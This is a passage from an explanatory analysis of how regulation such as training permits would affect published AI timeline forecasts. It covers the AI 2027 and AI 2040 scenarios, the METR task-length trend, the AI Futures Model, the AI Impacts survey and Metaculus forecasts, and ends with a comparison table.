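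The committee's power comes from a contract with one company, so no other developer needs the committee's consent. The vote also concerns the use of a model that OpenBrain has already built. This makes the power more like a stop order than a training permit, except that the company shares in the decision. Congress plays almost no part in the slowdown. It subpoenas executives and officials, but the only measure it passes provides payments to displaced workers.

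A month later in the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. This is harsher for the five companies than being refused a permit, but it speeds up OpenBrain. Their chief executives agree to it in return for a place in the merged project. According to a note in the scenario, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" without their agreement. In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a mutual pause but fail to agree on one.

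The slowdown in this ending lasts only months. Agent-4 could speed up AI research about 70-fold compared with humans working alone, while its first replacement speeds it up 20-fold. Each month at the lower speed loses 50 months of research at the human pace, which a system as fast as Agent-4 could make up in about three weeks. By February 2028, a later replacement reaches 200-fold. A government that waits until AI does most of the research can therefore impose a drastic restriction and still delay superintelligence very little.

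The scenario gives no probability that a government will slow AI. The AI Futures Project first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible, and then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. In the story, OpenBrain builds an AI that codes better than its best engineers by April 2027, six months before the committee exists. If governments act that late, regulation will have little effect on when AI can replace programmers and more effect on when it surpasses experts in every field.

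The scenario's politics have been less accurate than its technology so far. When the group graded its predictions in the summer of 2026, it found that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. The biggest error was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. In the scenario, China had also merged its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, however, came in June 2026, 16 months before the fictional committee's vote. These differences matter little for a forecast of what is technically possible, but they are a reason to doubt anyone's predictions of what governments will do, including whether they will require permits.

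### Extending the METR trend

The numerical forecast published with the scenario, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder," an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no "government or self-imposed slowdown," so its simulations exclude training permits and every other deliberate delay.

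One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Whitfill and colleagues also used it. Its seven-month doubling time may have shortened to 3.5 months since 2024, though the shorter figure is based on few models. Lifland and Jurkovic used 4.5 months.

In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks 960 times as long, or 240 working hours (about a month and a half). That takes about 10 doublings, which at 4.5 months each would end in December 2028. Lifland thought the tasks would have to be about 10 working years long by METR's measure, mainly because real projects are messier than METR's tests. That takes about 16 doublings, which at the same pace would end in the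 spring of 2031. The full simulations give earlier medians because in them AI speeds up its own development, and doublings may get easier as tasks get longer.

Even if the two forecasters agreed about a permit law, they would expect it to delay these dates by very different amounts, because they disagree about how far AI has to go. Suppose a permit requirement took effect in January 2028 and raised the doubling time from 4.5 months to nine. Jurkovic's date would slip by 11 months, because fewer than three doublings would remain, and Lifland's would slip by more than three years, because almost nine would remain.

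The other method starts from a test of AI research skills called RE-Bench. It forecasts when AI will match the best humans on the test, then adds time for the gaps between the test and real work. In this method, Lifland and Jurkovic do halve the growth rate of compute from 2029, but only because companies may struggle to keep raising their spending. They could model a permit requirement the same way. A restriction starting in 2029 would probably have little effect on the median, since it would come too late for about half of the simulated futures. When Lifland later revised the compute schedule, the median moved by two months under this method and not at all under the other.

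After running the simulations, the forecasters adjusted their dates for everything the models left out. Lifland moved his median from 2028 to 2030, and Jurkovic moved his from 2027 to 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, moved their combined median by about a year, from 2032 to 2033, as the company's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* also reports. These adjustments covered geopolitics, the economy and possible mistakes in the models, and none of the forecasters gave a separate figure for regulation. Regulation may account for none of the change, because the whole forecast assumes no government slowdown.

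METR's own extrapolation has no adjustment of this kind. Its 2025 paper extended the trend in past results and projected that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. The trend reflects whatever slowed or helped AI between 2019 and 2025, when no government required approval for training. Anyone who uses it to forecast the 2030s assumes that this won't change.

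### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced these methods with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model also starts from METR's trend, but its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. It then estimates how long AI takes to match the best researchers at choosing experiments, and how fast AI improves once it no longer needs those researchers.

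The group lists several things that a simple extension of METR's trend misses. Shortages of chips, money, people or energy could slow progress, and AI that helps with research could speed it up. Regulation is neither on this list nor among Lifland's main adjustments. Lifland moved the median the model gave him for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the date by which arrival is 90 percent likely from 2062 to 2085. An unlikely but very long government ban would mostly affect this 90 percent date, but his stated reasons are technical.

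For a while it was unclear whether these dates allowed for regulation. An earlier post by the AI Futures Project described its all-things-considered forecasts as forecasts of "what will happen in the world," which would have to include government action. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that the group's supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this" and some had assumed there was none. They decided that all their later forecasts would assume the fastest technically feasible progress, which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

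The decision makes the newer dates easier to interpret, and it is a reason to treat the older ones as conditional too. The group still publishes "all-things-considered" adjustments, but these now cover only technical factors. Readers who take the phrase literally will wrongly assume that the forecasters have allowed for a permit law.

The same update includes a simpler calculation that shows where a permit would matter. It uses the "uplift" from AI, meaning how many times faster programmers work with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that uplift is 2 today and will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. He assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the first half of 2028.

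A permit requirement would affect this calculation through compute, by delaying the larger model that produces the next increase in uplift, since officials can't cap uplift directly. The full model can now represent such a delay because the group recently added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for development. But the group's published dates don't include such a policy. The effect might be smaller than in older compute-based models, because better software accounts for most of the progress in most of the group's simulations.

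The model also uses revenue as an indicator of progress, which could mislead forecasters if a government required approval to release AI systems. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. Under such a law, companies could train better systems without being allowed to sell them. Revenue would then grow more slowly than capability, and forecasts that extrapolate revenue would place advanced AI too far in the future.

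Whether a permit law could delay the Automated Coder depends heavily on whose forecast is right. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, which would bring it to about the start of 2031. If Congress passed a permit law in 2027 and officials finished writing the rules in January 2029, the requirement would probably come too late by Kokotajlo's median but in time by Lifland's. Brendan Halstead, also in the group, gives a 60 percent chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030. If he is right, a permit requirement that began that month could affect the arrival date only in the remaining 40 percent of cases.

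These medians also move quickly for technical reasons. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the original forecasters moved toward later dates during 2025, and then Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back toward earlier ones in early 2026. A shift of a year and a half in one quarter is larger than most of the adjustments the same forecasters made in 2025 for factors outside their models.

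### Scenarios in which governments slow training

The AI Futures Project published its second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040.

In the story, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, a series of alarming AI advances in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it is losing control, while analysts keep warning that China will carry on if America slows down alone. The two countries reach a deal in 2029. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing power and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint system in which the leading companies must publish their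 algorithms and give others access to their models. The deal also bans rapid "intelligence explosions," in which AI systems speed up their own development. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy computing power that the other has built since it was made, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The opening pause is a temporary ban, since developers have nobody to apply to for permission, and the duty to publish is a disclosure rule. The ban on intelligence explosions is closer to a permit requirement, because someone has to judge which training runs are safe to allow. It would be a training permit if American law required developers to wait for officials to make that judgment before each run, and a stop order if officials instead inspected runs already in progress and halted the dangerous ones. Either system could produce the ten-year delay, so a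 forecaster could expect the scenario to come true without expecting a permit requirement.

The more likely such a deal is, the more it should lower a forecast that assumes no slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2032 if nobody slows it down. If any deal were sure to take effect before superintelligence arrived and to hold through 2032, a 5 percent chance of a deal would lower the forecast to 57 percent, and a 20 percent chance would lower it to 48 percent. The true effect would be smaller, because superintelligence might come before the deal or the deal might collapse.

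A permit requirement would be easier to put in a domestic law than in a treaty, and Congress could pass one without waiting for China. But the delay would probably be much shorter than ten years, because Chinese developers could keep training models.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman doubts that the United States or China could carry out Plan A. He argues that a state's abilities are specific to particular tasks. China can finance infrastructure and direct its companies, but it is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and more technical experts, but it can't redirect companies and infrastructure quickly. Plan A needs both countries to have both sets of strengths. This is a serious objection to a ten-year agreement, but it has less force against a domestic permit for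 a handful of companies, since American agencies already license reactors and aircraft.

Commenters on the announcement also disagree about how much time a limit on large training runs would gain. One argues that researchers who can share ideas freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wants restrictions on publishing new methods. Another replies that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute. A third would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of compute, and says this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. None of them offers data for these figures. The dispute matters for any permit based on a compute threshold, because a permit office would never see a dangerous run below the threshold.

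A stricter version, called Plan S, would halt AI development completely. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives two reasons for preferring Plan A. A complete pause would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps leaving the world worse off than before, and it couldn't stop every secret project. If the first reason is correct, a forecaster who expects a ban should model it as a long delay rather than a permanent stop.

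*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty closer to Plan S. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs with compute thresholds, tracks AI chips to check compliance, and prohibits research that leads toward superintelligence. Like a permit requirement, the limits would apply before a run started. But the proposal doesn't forecast when countries might sign the treaty, so it can't supply a date or a delay for a timeline.

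### Surveys and crowds

In 2023, AI Impacts conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, asking 2,778 of them when machines would outperform people. It told them to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption." Those who did would have left out a nuclear war, and probably a ban on AI research. Some may also have left out a permit requirement with a four-month review, while others may have counted it as part of normal life, so the survey's dates depend on assumptions about permits that nobody can state exactly.

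According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's median was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. The two dates should be close together, since occupations are made up of tasks. Answers also changed a great deal depending on whether researchers gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. If a change of wording can move the median by 69 years, the survey is too imprecise to detect a delay of a year or two from regulation.

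Metaculus asks when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and does not tell forecasters to ignore wars or laws, so a careful forecaster should include the chance of a permit requirement. According to the AI Futures Project, an aggregate of Metaculus forecasts and Manifold markets put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent at the end of 2025. But forecasters submit only a date, so their forecasts don't show how much delay they expect from regulation. A median of 2030 could come from people who expect no regulation, or from people who expect AGI to be possible in 2028 and regulation to delay it by two years.

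One of the main Metaculus questions is when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced." A requirement to get a permit before training would delay both the system and the date on which the question resolves. If a company trained the system but kept it secret, or held it back while waiting for release approval, that would delay only the resolution date.

Subtracting the conditional survey's date from the unconditional crowd forecast does not isolate the effect of regulation. Regulation should make the unconditional date later than the conditional one, but the crowd's date is 17 years earlier than even the survey's earlier date. The two groups answered about two years apart, during which AI improved quickly, and their questions used different definitions. Those differences outweigh any effect of the groups' views about governments.

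Isolating the effect of government action on a forecast would require the same people to give two dates for the same milestone, one that allows for government action and one that assumes none. The closest published result is the Swift Centre panel's estimate for TED-AI, but it does not separate regulation from voluntary restraint by companies.

### When AI exists and when it changes things

Some predictions set aside regulation that limits how AI is used, but not regulation that stops it from being trained. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes tests for whether Anthropic's prediction has come true. One is that AI could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, if "regulation didn't prevent this." A law that reserved legal work for human lawyers would therefore not make the prediction wrong, but a refused training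 permit could, because AI capable of doing the work might not exist.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus mainly on the later stage, when AI changes how people live and work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep rising quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organizations adapt. They could therefore accept an early date for the Automated Coder and still expect the economy to change slowly.

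On this view, requiring a training permit would delay AI's effects by less than it delayed the model. Suppose companies need eight years to reorganize around AI and can do most of that with the models they already have. If a new model arrived a year late, they would often still be reorganizing. Rules on release and use would matter more, since they determine when organizations can start. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, even though governments have slowed AI development for years, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

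On capability, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. The models that extend METR's trend rely on coding, which is unusually easy to check. Lifland allows for this by adding six months for AI to learn to work without outside feedback, while Jurkovic adds three and the FutureSearch forecasters add 18. The AI Futures Project also calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. If the gap is as wide as Kapoor and colleagues think, TED-AI could arrive long after the Automated Coder, which would give governments more time to pass a permit law first.

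The table lists the main forecasts by milestone. Dates are medians unless the table says otherwise.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Treatment of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | 2027 in the story | Government steps in later, through a contract |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, Lifland's simulation | Superhuman coder | 2028 | Excluded |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, Lifland's adjusted date | Superhuman coder | 2030 | No separate figure, possibly excluded |
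| FutureSearch, adjusted date | Superhuman coder | 2033 | No separate figure, possibly excluded |
| METR's trend | Many month-long software tasks | By 2030 | Assumes past conditions continue |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 | Unclear at the time, adjusted mainly for technical reasons |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear at the time |
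| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | Excluded |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Superintelligence | 2030 without a deal, 2040 with one | Ten-year delay, as a recommendation |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Partly excluded |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 | Partly excluded |
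| Metaculus and Manifold aggregate, late 2025 | AGI, several definitions | 2030 | Included, but no separate figure |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | AI's effects on society | None given | Concerns adoption more than training |
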